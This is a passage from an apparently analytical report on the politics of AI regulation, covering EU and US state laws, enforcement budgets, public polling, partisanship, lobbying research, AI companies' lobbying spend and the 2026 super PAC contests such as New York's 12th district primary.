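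Industry wanted more time partly for this reason. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the Act. Civil-society groups such as European Digital Rights opposed the omnibus as a rollback of protections, since companies already use AI to screen job applicants and judge benefit claims. Companies can't follow standards that don't exist yet, but many of the experts who write the standards work for companies that will have to follow them. Those companies have little reason to hurry if missing a deadline postpones the law.

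The rules for general-purpose models were not delayed. They had applied since August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, as planned. One reason is that these rules did not have to wait for the standards bodies. Independent experts had drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, and most of the leading American developers signed at least part of it, although Meta refused. The rules also bind far fewer companies, and one office in Brussels enforces them, whereas the high-risk rules depend on authorities in 27 countries.

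This is encouraging for frontier safety laws, which also cover a few companies and use similar safety plans. But the Commission has had its powers only since August, so it is too early to tell whether it will fine a large American developer.

### Who will enforce the rules?

Even an unchanged law can have little effect if the agency responsible for it lacks staff. Colorado's 2024 law gave state agencies no new money because analysts assumed it did not apply to existing state computer systems. Software suppliers then added generative AI to many ordinary products, and the state had to start cataloguing them, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026). For the replacement law, the state gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post to write the rules. The bill originally required $100,403 and 0.8 of a post, but new information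 from the department lowered both figures, according to the Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026).

The funding lasts one year, after which the department must handle complaints about AI with its existing deceptive trade practices staff. Nobody expects it to inspect AI systems routinely on that budget. It will mostly wait for complaints from people who may not understand why a system turned them down.

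The federal record is also poor. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked how US agencies had carried out two executive orders and a statute on AI. They broke the three measures into 45 requirements and searched public records for proof that agencies had met each one. They could verify fewer than 40 per cent, though agencies may have met others without publishing proof. Almost half of the agencies they examined, including some that clearly used machine learning, had not published the required list of their AI uses. The study predates the most capable current models and the agencies' later hiring, so it does not measure the agencies' present capacity.

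Those requirements applied to the government itself. Supervising a frontier developer is harder, because the company knows much more about its models than its regulator does and can pay specialists several times a government salary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation cannot compel a developer to cooperate. Congress gave its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for 2024. The Great American AI Act draft would have provided an average of $100 million a year.

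The EU AI Office, part of the Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025. Not all of them supervise models, since the office also promotes AI research and coordinates policy. In its original omnibus proposal, the Commission also wanted the office to supervise many AI products that companies build on their own models, which would give the same specialists more work.

Independent audits would shift some of the work to private firms, but those firms also need scarce specialists. If ten developers met the threshold in Illinois, the state's new law would require ten audits a year, and the federal draft, which calls for audits every six months, would require twenty. With so few audits, training or hiring a few hundred people might solve a shortage of auditors. Independence could be a more lasting problem. An auditing firm with only ten possible clients would find it hard to risk offending one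 of them, especially when, as in Illinois, the client chooses and pays the auditor.

Audits can also take place without changing much. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that companies followed New York City's bias audit procedure but left fixing bias to other rules. The same could happen with a frontier developer, because an auditor can report that the developer broke its safety plan but can't make it withdraw the model.

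### Writing a law that lasts

Simple thresholds, such as a count of computing operations or a company's revenue, are fairly easy to check, so an agency can quickly tell which companies the law covers. Colorado's replacement law instead applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, and businesses and consumer groups spent much of 2026 arguing about the attorney general's rules for applying it. A simple number can become outdated as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. Letting an agency update the threshold reduces this risk but gives companies another decision to lobby over.

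A dedicated budget makes a law more likely to work, and it pays for officials who know the subject and want the programme to continue. Congress can still cut the money each year without repealing the law. Fees from developers would be harder to cut, but an agency that depends on a few companies for its income may become reluctant to confront them.

Phasing in duties gives companies time to prepare and can win over a hesitant governor, as it did in Colorado. But the hardest duties usually start last, so opponents can remove them before anyone has seen them work. Legislators changed Colorado's impact assessments and the EU's high-risk rules before they took effect. Illinois's audits do not begin until January 2028, which makes them the most vulnerable part of that law. Legislators could reduce this risk by starting a small version early, such as an audit of one part of the safety plan.

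It is harder to predict which duties will survive. Gaikwad and colleagues trace the federal rules on agencies' own use of AI. A 2020 requirement that agencies list their AI systems has lasted, but a 2024 requirement to notify people and let them opt out was gone by April 2025. Colorado kept notice to individuals but dropped the internal assessments. Perhaps the organisations that had to comply got rid of the duty they found most burdensome in each case, though two cases are not much evidence.

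Review dates let legislators correct mistakes, which matters when models change faster than statutes. They also give opponents a scheduled chance to reopen the whole law, when public interest may be lower than when it passed. A sunset clause carries a greater risk, because opponents only have to block the renewal. A required review that leaves the law in force would allow corrections, but opponents would have to win a vote to repeal the law.

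## Does public support turn into votes?

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want rules for AI. This support gives a legislator little reason to back a particular bill unless voters would still want it after hearing its drawbacks and would remember how the legislator voted at the next election.

In spring 2025, Gallup asked a nationally representative sample of adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent chose the rules, 9 per cent chose speed and 11 per cent were unsure. Support for the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among both Republicans and independents. The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that similar shares of Republicans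 (50 per cent) and Democrats (51 per cent) felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

The wording of Gallup's question favored regulation. Gallup asked whether the government should "maintain" rules, although federal law had hardly any for AI developers, and it combined safety with data security. Someone who wants their medical records protected and has never heard of a frontier model would give the same answer as someone who wants a licensing law, and Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

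The same survey found less agreement on specifics. Nearly everyone (97 per cent) agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, but only 54 per cent wanted the government to write them for companies, about as many as wanted companies to write shared rules together. Seventy-two per cent wanted independent experts to test AI before release, compared with 48 per cent for the government and 37 per cent for the companies themselves. This is a better sign for independent audits than for licensing, though the audits Illinois requires are not safety tests.

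### What happens when the question names a cost

Other pollsters have put the choice differently. The table compares Gallup's question with those in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and a CNBC poll reported in UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*.

| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
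|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), spring 2025 | Keep safety and data-security rules even if slower, or develop as fast as possible | 80% to 9% |
| Axios, May 2025 | Develop AI slowly and get it right first time, or quickly despite mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
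| UA.News (CNBC), October 2026 | Pause advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, or continue so as not to fall behind China | 52% to 32% |

In the Fox News poll, respondents preferred caution to speed by about four to one, even when the question set caution against competition with China. In the CNBC poll, where caution meant a pause, only a narrow majority chose it. Support therefore seems to depend more on how strong the measure is than on whether the question mentions China. The Future of Life Institute found more support for a pause, but it campaigns for one, and its question did not set a pause against competition with China. The polls also differ in date and sample, so the comparison is rough.

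The parties also disagree more about pausing AI development than about regulating AI in general. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites CNBC's finding that about 55 per cent of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27 per cent favoured a pause.

None of these questions named a cost that people would bear themselves, such as a higher price for software they use at work, but opponents of a real bill would. Voters also showed no clear support for Congress taking over from the states. In the December Fox News poll, 28 per cent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president.

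Views of AI itself depend on what the pollster asks about. In November 2025, half of voters called AI a good thing in their daily lives but only 37 per cent thought it good for society, according to Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*. A year later, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll found a similar gap, with 57 per cent of adults saying AI was bad for society and 50 per cent saying it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked about using AI in science and technology, 45 per cent expected it to make the average person's life better and 35 per cent expected it to make it worse.

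### Data centres and catastrophe

The salience of AI, meaning how much it weighs with voters when they choose between candidates, was low but rising in 2026. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16 per cent of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December, but far fewer than named the cost of living. In an October NBC poll, 3 per cent of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

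*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in NBC's November exit poll 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. This seems to contradict the evidence above, but a voter can name only one issue as the most important, and can call half a dozen things major factors when an interviewer reads them out. The economy, corruption and the state of democracy still ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The networks have usually shared one exit poll, so this may not be independent confirmation.

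Some news outlets also describe NBC's question as being about data centres, and others as being about AI and data centres. Either way, the 56 per cent includes people who were worried only about their electricity bills. The exit poll measured opinion on AI separately, and NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters said it would do society more harm than good, but this doesn't show how many people based their vote on AI.

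Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on an August 2026 survey in which researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Only 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry. Distrust of AI and opposition to data centres are connected, since CBS News found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were the ones who opposed a data centre nearby. But a frontier safety law would not save water or lower utility bills, so it would not address most of these complaints.

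Fewer people worry about catastrophe than about ordinary harms. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 73 per cent of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 per cent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, while 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. That is still a large share, given that most of those people had probably not considered the danger a few years earlier.

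Which party seems more worried about AI also depends on the question. In October, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. But in March, Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported that 52 per cent of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI eventually taking control of humans, and that concern was highest among very conservative voters (63 per cent) and MAGA supporters (61 per cent). The wording may explain this, since a person can be very concerned about something they think unlikely. Republicans may also have changed their minds after Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". Two polls with different questions cannot show which explanation is right, but the answer affects whether a safety bill can win Republican votes.

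### Do majorities get their way?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They estimated support among people with middle incomes and among those richer than 90 per cent of the population, and scored the balance of support and opposition among the main interest groups. The support of average citizens predicted whether a policy passed when considered alone, but made almost no difference once Gilens and Page accounted for the affluent and the interest groups. They also found a strong bias towards the status quo. When 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43 per cent of the time.

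Critics accepted the data but disputed the conclusion about average citizens. The views of affluent and middle-income people were so closely correlated that a regression could hardly separate their influence, and Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the model could greatly underestimate the influence of the middle group. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent got the result they wanted in 53 per cent of those cases and the middle group in 47 per cent. Peter Enns made a related criticism, and Gilens replied that people who win only when the rich agree with them have "democracy by coincidence", which can end whenever the two groups disagree.

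The views of richer voters and voters overall may have begun to diverge on AI. In April 2026, 54 per cent of voters in households earning $100,000 or more had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 43 per cent of all voters, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. But the status quo bias is the more useful finding for a safety bill, because it holds regardless of who is right about the influence of the rich. Gallup did not ask about a specific change, so its 80 per cent does not imply a 43 per cent chance of a federal law, but the comparison shows that even overwhelming support guarantees little.

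In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated opinion in each US state on 39 policies, from abortion to education, and compared it with state law. States where more people supported a policy were much more likely to have it, yet policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Both would be true if states adopted a policy only once about 65 per cent of people supported it. Policy would then follow opinion closely, but majorities of 55 or 60 per cent would still lose.

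Lax and Phillips found that policy matched opinion more often on salient issues and in states with professional legislatures, meaning those with long sessions, good pay and plenty of staff. The three states with frontier safety laws all have highly professional legislatures, but Democrats run all three, so these cases can't separate the effect of professionalism from that of party control. Low salience may help explain how Governor Hochul could remove the ban on risky releases from New York's bill, because few voters would have noticed.

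### How an issue becomes partisan

Support in both parties can disappear once party leaders take opposite sides. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) looked for the point where this starts to happen with AI. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it, a response rate of about 2 per cent. They combined the survey with case studies of four AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

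The legislators agreed on general aims. Ninety-six per cent wanted AI to be managed carefully, and 65 per cent said it was better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than something easy to address.

The legislators agreed less about means. Two-thirds of Democrats favoured formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving government more expertise in AI. Only 45 per cent of all the legislators would support requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. As with the public, fewer supported a specific requirement than supported regulation in general.

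The survey is weak evidence of agreement between the parties. Legislators who answer an emailed survey about AI are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. None of the respondents came from California or Texas, and 65 per cent were Republicans, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators. With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, a party gap smaller than about 18 points on an evenly split question would usually not be statistically significant. The large gaps the survey found are therefore more reliable than its failure to find smaller ones.

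From the survey and the cases, Jacobson and colleagues identify four possible triggers of party conflict:

- how people define the problem
- which policy tool the bill uses
- which groups take part in the debate
- which policy field the bill falls into, such as criminal justice or education

Idaho's 2019 law covers software that estimates whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. Its Republican sponsor first proposed requiring proof that such tools were free of racial bias. Opponents denied that the tools were biased, so he dropped the requirement and argued for transparency instead. The Republican-led legislature then voted unanimously to open the tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. The bill also had help from the bail insurance industry, which the tools threatened because insurers lose business when courts release more people without bail. The head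 of the industry's trade group was central to drafting the bill.

The same year, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that made employers tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to analyse their video interviews. In 2021 the legislature added a duty for some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired, and a small group of Republicans voted against it. The new duty carried no penalty, but it raised the subject of race and required more of businesses.

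Colorado's two laws differed more in their partisan support. A 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI set ten insurance associations against twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a bill pausing new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican votes, even though it was a stronger measure. Six academics supported it, only two witnesses opposed it, and the police were divided. Jacobson and colleagues also credit the bill's coverage of both schools and police, which kept the debate from becoming a standard fight over crime. They call this "subsystem shopping", meaning that a bill's supporters attach a new issue to whichever policy field divides the parties least.

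These comparisons are suggestive, but the two Colorado bills differed in all four triggers, so the cases can't show which trigger mattered most. The study also covers only bills that became law, and Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that conflict may have stopped others. None of the bills studied concerned frontier models.

They warn that early agreement on AI may have been a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept notice and consent rules as the limit of regulation, while Democrats accepted them as a first step. If they are right, agreement should shrink as bills become more demanding, lobbying becomes better organised and AI gets tied to issues closely identified with one party.

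Colorado's later record fits the triggers well. The 2026 replacement for its law on algorithmic discrimination dropped the duty of care and passed by a much wider margin than the original. But the replacement also required much less of companies, so the change of subject may not fully explain the wider margin.

Frontier safety bills have not followed the predicted path so far. Illinois's yearly audit requirement is far more demanding than a notice to job applicants, yet nobody in the state's House voted against it. In Congress, the Great American AI Act draft and the SAFE AI Act outline each had authors from both parties. Preemption has divided Republicans from one another as much as from Democrats. One possible reason is that catastrophic risk was not associated with either party when these bills appeared. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reported that in March 2026, 20 per cent of voters thought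 Republicans were better at handling AI, 19 per cent chose Democrats, and 33 per cent said neither was doing well.

There are still signs of a partisan split. No Republican-led state has enacted a frontier safety law, and only Republicans voted against the one in Illinois. Pew found the parties equally worried about AI in 2025, but by April 2026, 53 per cent of Republicans viewed it favourably and 61 per cent of Democrats viewed it unfavourably, according to Fox News. The parties were closer on regulation. Most Republicans and most Democrats thought the federal government was doing too little, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the October poll by the Washington Post and its partners.

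### What the 2026 election shows

Many of the Democrats who won in November 2026 had campaigned against data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms. Voters also approved nearly all the local ballot measures restricting data centres, which is the clearest evidence that opposition to data centres can decide a vote when they are the only issue.

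The contests between candidates are much harder to interpret. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that in the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue, and about 4 in 10 said they wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump. This is evidence against the view of one analyst, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, that the result looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. Given the large national swing, Democrats would probably have won many of these seats without mentioning AI.

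The August survey described in Talking Points Memo offers some evidence that opposition to data centres affects votes. People who opposed them were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But voters often adopt the views of candidates they already like, so the link could run the other way. Most Republicans told CBS News that they opposed a data centre in their area, and most of them still voted Republican. Reason cites an analysis of campaign advertising in which Democrats who featured data centres tended to do worse than those who did not. That evidence is also weak, since candidates in difficult races may choose different advertisements from those in safe ones.

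A better test would compare similar districts where one Democrat campaigned on AI safety and another did not, or survey the same voters before and after they learned of a candidate's record on the issue. The exit polls did neither. They were also conducted after some Republicans, including Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, had turned against data centres, which narrowed the difference between the parties on that issue.

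Winning on the issue could also make a federal law harder to pass. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that a poll for the climate campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power had an interest in that result. But if AI comes to be seen as a Democratic issue, Republican senators will have more reason to oppose a safety bill that needs some of their votes.

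Legislators' beliefs about what decided the election may matter as much as the actual cause. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) quotes a memo that the Senate Republicans' campaign committee wrote while Jon Husted was defending his seat in Ohio. The committee called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and predicted that politicians everywhere would avoid data centres if he lost and they were blamed. Husted lost, and a senator who takes that warning seriously can respond by opposing the next data centre in the state, without voting for any rule on frontier models.

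## How much do lobbying and campaign money decide?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) examined 98 issues in American federal policy and found that the side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time. But money helped defenders of existing policy more reliably than it helped people seeking change, and companies that oppose an AI safety law are usually defending existing policy.

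Research on lobbying often looks at famous fights or bills that reached a vote, which leaves out the many proposals that get nowhere. Baumgartner and colleagues drew a random sample of organisations from federal lobbying records, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. The answers ranged from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, grouped the participants into sides by the result they wanted, and followed each issue for about four years.

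Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. Where the researchers could compare the two sides' money, the side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52 per cent of issues, and the side that gave more to campaigns did so on 47 per cent. One reason for these near-even results is that spending by one side attracts spending by the other. Rich groups often faced other rich groups, and only 19 issues had a large imbalance. Of those, the richer side won 5 of the 12 where it wanted a change and 6 of the 7 where it wanted to keep things as they were.

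Those are small numbers, but a statistical model of all the sides gave similar results. The table shows the model's estimates of a side's chance of success within two years.

| Situation | Defending existing policy | Seeking a change |
|---|---|---|
| Few resources compared with opponents | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Many resources compared with opponents | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| President's administration not on the other side | 0.88 | 0.24 |
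| President's administration on the other side | 0.29 | 0.06 |

On these estimates, a safety coalition would probably fail in its first two years even if it had far more money than the AI companies. Opposition from the president did more damage than a lack of resources. President Trump's resistance to new rules may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the companies' budgets, though the companies lobby the White House too.

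Money isn't always enough to pass a bill, even when there is almost no opposition. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign to abolish a 3 per cent telephone tax dating from the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups backed the repeal, and the House passed it in May 2000 with two votes against. Senate leaders had other priorities, so supporters attached it to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next session the budget surplus was gone, and the repeal no longer had a chance of passing.

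The study has two relevant limits. Existing policy already reflects past lobbying, so a group can have benefited greatly from its spending without any recent victories. The fieldwork also took place before super PACs existed.

Its results seem to conflict with those of Gilens and Page, who found that interest groups' positions did help predict policy. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that both can be right if total spending cancels out but the positions of a few established groups still count. But Baumgartner and colleagues tested something close to this by counting how many of the lobbies on *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful were on each side, and they found no link with success.

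### Help for allies

Lobbyists mostly visit legislators who already agree with them. If they mainly changed minds, they should spend most of their time with undecided legislators instead. Vote-buying does not explain this well either. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, cite an estimate that farm groups increased their contributions by only $180 per vote bought during the debate on the 1985 farm bill, which they suggest is an implausibly low price for a vote.

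Hall and Deardorff's explanation starts from legislators' shortage of time and staff. Voting is easy, but writing a bill, finding cosponsors and negotiating amendments take work, and every legislator cares about more issues than the office can handle. In their account, lobbyists supply research, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already share their group's aim, which lets those legislators do more on the issue without changing their goals.

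This should matter a lot for frontier AI, because few congressional offices have anyone who understands how developers test a model. A company that brings a draft definition of "catastrophic risk" saves an allied legislator weeks of work. The theory also explains why groups with no campaign money get meetings, since a legislator may need their expertise just as much. It predicts less about roll-call votes, so a study of votes alone could miss most of what lobbyists achieve.

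Campaign donations can help donors get meetings with more senior officials. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* describes an experiment in which CREDO Action, a liberal group, asked 191 House offices in 2013 to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All of these members had given to political campaigns, but the group's emails described them as donors to a randomly chosen third of the offices and as constituents to the rest.

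| Who attended | "Donors" | "Constituents" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior staff member, or the member | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. Because the offices were assigned at random, shared ideology can't explain the difference, as it could in earlier research. The numbers are small, however. About 8 of 64 offices sent the member or chief of staff to meet donors, compared with about 3 of 127 for constituents. Nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, but Kalla and Broockman consider that too few to show anything about legislative results.

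In a later experiment, however, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors got better access (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). This is compatible with the earlier result, because officials must by law answer a records request, while a chief of staff can choose whom to meet.

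### What the AI companies spend and want

Lobbying firms in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) reported that six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) had 307 lobbyists between them in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

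The older technology companies still spend the most. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.99 million on federal lobbying, Google $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). But the AI developers' spending is growing faster. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in all of 2025 and about $5.6 million in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI spent about $3.7 million in those nine months. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that both companies set records in the third quarter, as did Nvidia. The $7.5 million in its headline comes from a watchdog group, while the three companies' own filings add up to $5.8 million. Nvidia also uses a different accounting method from the other two, so small differences between its figures and theirs mean little.

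These totals cover everything a company lobbies about. Much of Meta's spending went on child safety and privacy. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) also points out that a filing which lists a bill doesn't show whether the company supports it. The table therefore sets the subjects of recent lobbying beside the companies' public positions.

| Company | Subjects of its federal lobbying in 2026 | Public position on AI rules |
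|---|---|---|
| Meta | Child safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy | Opposed California's SB 1047; refused to sign the EU's code of practice |
| Nvidia | Chip exports, competition, quantum computing | Opposed giving American buyers priority for advanced chips |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity testing, oversight of frontier models, copyright, antitrust protection for sharing information | Prefers federal rules; backed both the Illinois audit law and a liability shield |
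| Anthropic | Chip exports, child safety, safety standards, data-centre electricity costs | Backed the California and Illinois safety laws; opposed the liability shield |

The table suggests that the money is less one-sided than Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI claimed when he told reporters that all of it was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic spends more on lobbying than OpenAI and favours binding rules, though it also has commercial reasons to lobby. Axios reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's models offline, and that the company had to negotiate with the administration. Some lobbying seeks government help instead of lighter rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that companies were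 as interested in an industrial policy that supports them as in deterring regulation.

### Two super PAC networks

Companies and executives spent far more on the 2026 elections than on lobbying. The election money went mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Two networks of super PACs and allied nonprofits opposed each other on AI.

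Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, advocates light federal rules that apply nationwide. Scripps News reports that it raised $125 million. HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that summarised an Intercept analysis of election records, reports that the group's largest donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $12.5 million in 2025. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

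Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later. The group wants stricter rules and opposes preemption of state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money. The company gave to Public First's nonprofit arm on the condition that none of the money go towards elections. HR NEWS reports that the company gave $20 million, while Scripps News reports that it gave half of the $80 million the nonprofit raised, or $40 million. The gift could still increase campaign spending, because a group that pays for research and staff with one donor's money can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

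By NDTV Profit's count in early November, Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won. Two of its races, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, were still undecided. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates had won.

The gap between Leading the Future's success rate of 85 per cent and Public First's 59 per cent could arise even if their money changed nothing, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 0.95 chance of winning without help, and that the other eight had even odds. About 42 of the 48 would win, or 88 per cent. Now suppose that Public First backed 5 candidates with a 0.95 chance and 12 with even odds. About 11 of the 17 would win without help, or 63 per cent. These splits are invented, but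 they produce success rates close to the real ones.

A fairer test would compare each result with the candidate's chances before the spending began. The election offers few cases for such a test because the networks largely avoided close contests in the autumn. HR NEWS reports that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The largest late exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in a heavily Republican state.

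Backing candidates who are already likely to win makes sense if donors want access rather than a different winner, but it doesn't guarantee that those candidates will agree with them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

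### The race in New York's 12th district

The networks fought each other most directly in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly, was running for the seat Representative Jerry Nadler was giving up. Bores proposed independent safety tests for frontier models and contingency plans that might include a way to shut AI down. Nadler and Governor Hochul both endorsed his main opponent, Micah Lasher, who was Nadler's protégé and had worked for Hochul.

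Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, which is more than Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in nine months. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, super PACs sympathetic to AI safety spent over $19 million to support him. More than $13 million of that came from Public First's network, $3.3 million from a group funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from a group backed by AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement. (NDTV Profit puts Public First's share at $15 million.)

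Lasher beat Bores by 39 per cent to 35. The AI industry's opponents outspent it by more than two to one, but Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also put at least $10 million behind Lasher. With Leading the Future's $8 million, that brought spending on Lasher's side to about $18 million, against $19 million on Bores's. Baumgartner and colleagues found that such almost even contests are typical.

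Bores may have lost because of Leading the Future's advertisements. If about one voter in fifty had switched from Lasher to him, the two would have tied, and spending $8 million could plausibly have changed that many votes. But Lasher was the favourite before the advertisements began. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, Kalshi, a prediction market, put Lasher's chance of winning at 61 per cent and Bores's at 10 per cent. The day before the vote, it put them at 68 and 31 per cent.

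According to HR NEWS, many observers suggested that the attacks helped Bores by letting him campaign against the AI industry. The polls are consistent with this. He trailed by nine points in April and by no more than four in May, when some polls had him ahead. But his allies' money arrived during the same months, much of it in response to the attacks, so nobody can separate its effect from theirs. Bloomberg's support and the endorsements may also explain part of his gain.

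The result is also a poor measure of how voters respond to AI safety, because Lasher did not run as an ally of the industry. He supported a national moratorium on building data centres and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either AI company. Transformer may still be right to conclude that AI safety is not yet a winning issue.

Two other legislators who sponsored state AI laws did better. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, and Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's 2024 law, both won House seats in November with Public First's help. Their wins show that sponsoring an AI law doesn't have to end a political career. They are weaker evidence that a sponsor can survive an attack like the one on Bores, because as of June he was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed. Both men were also Democrats running in a very good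 year for their party.

### What the money is likely to buy

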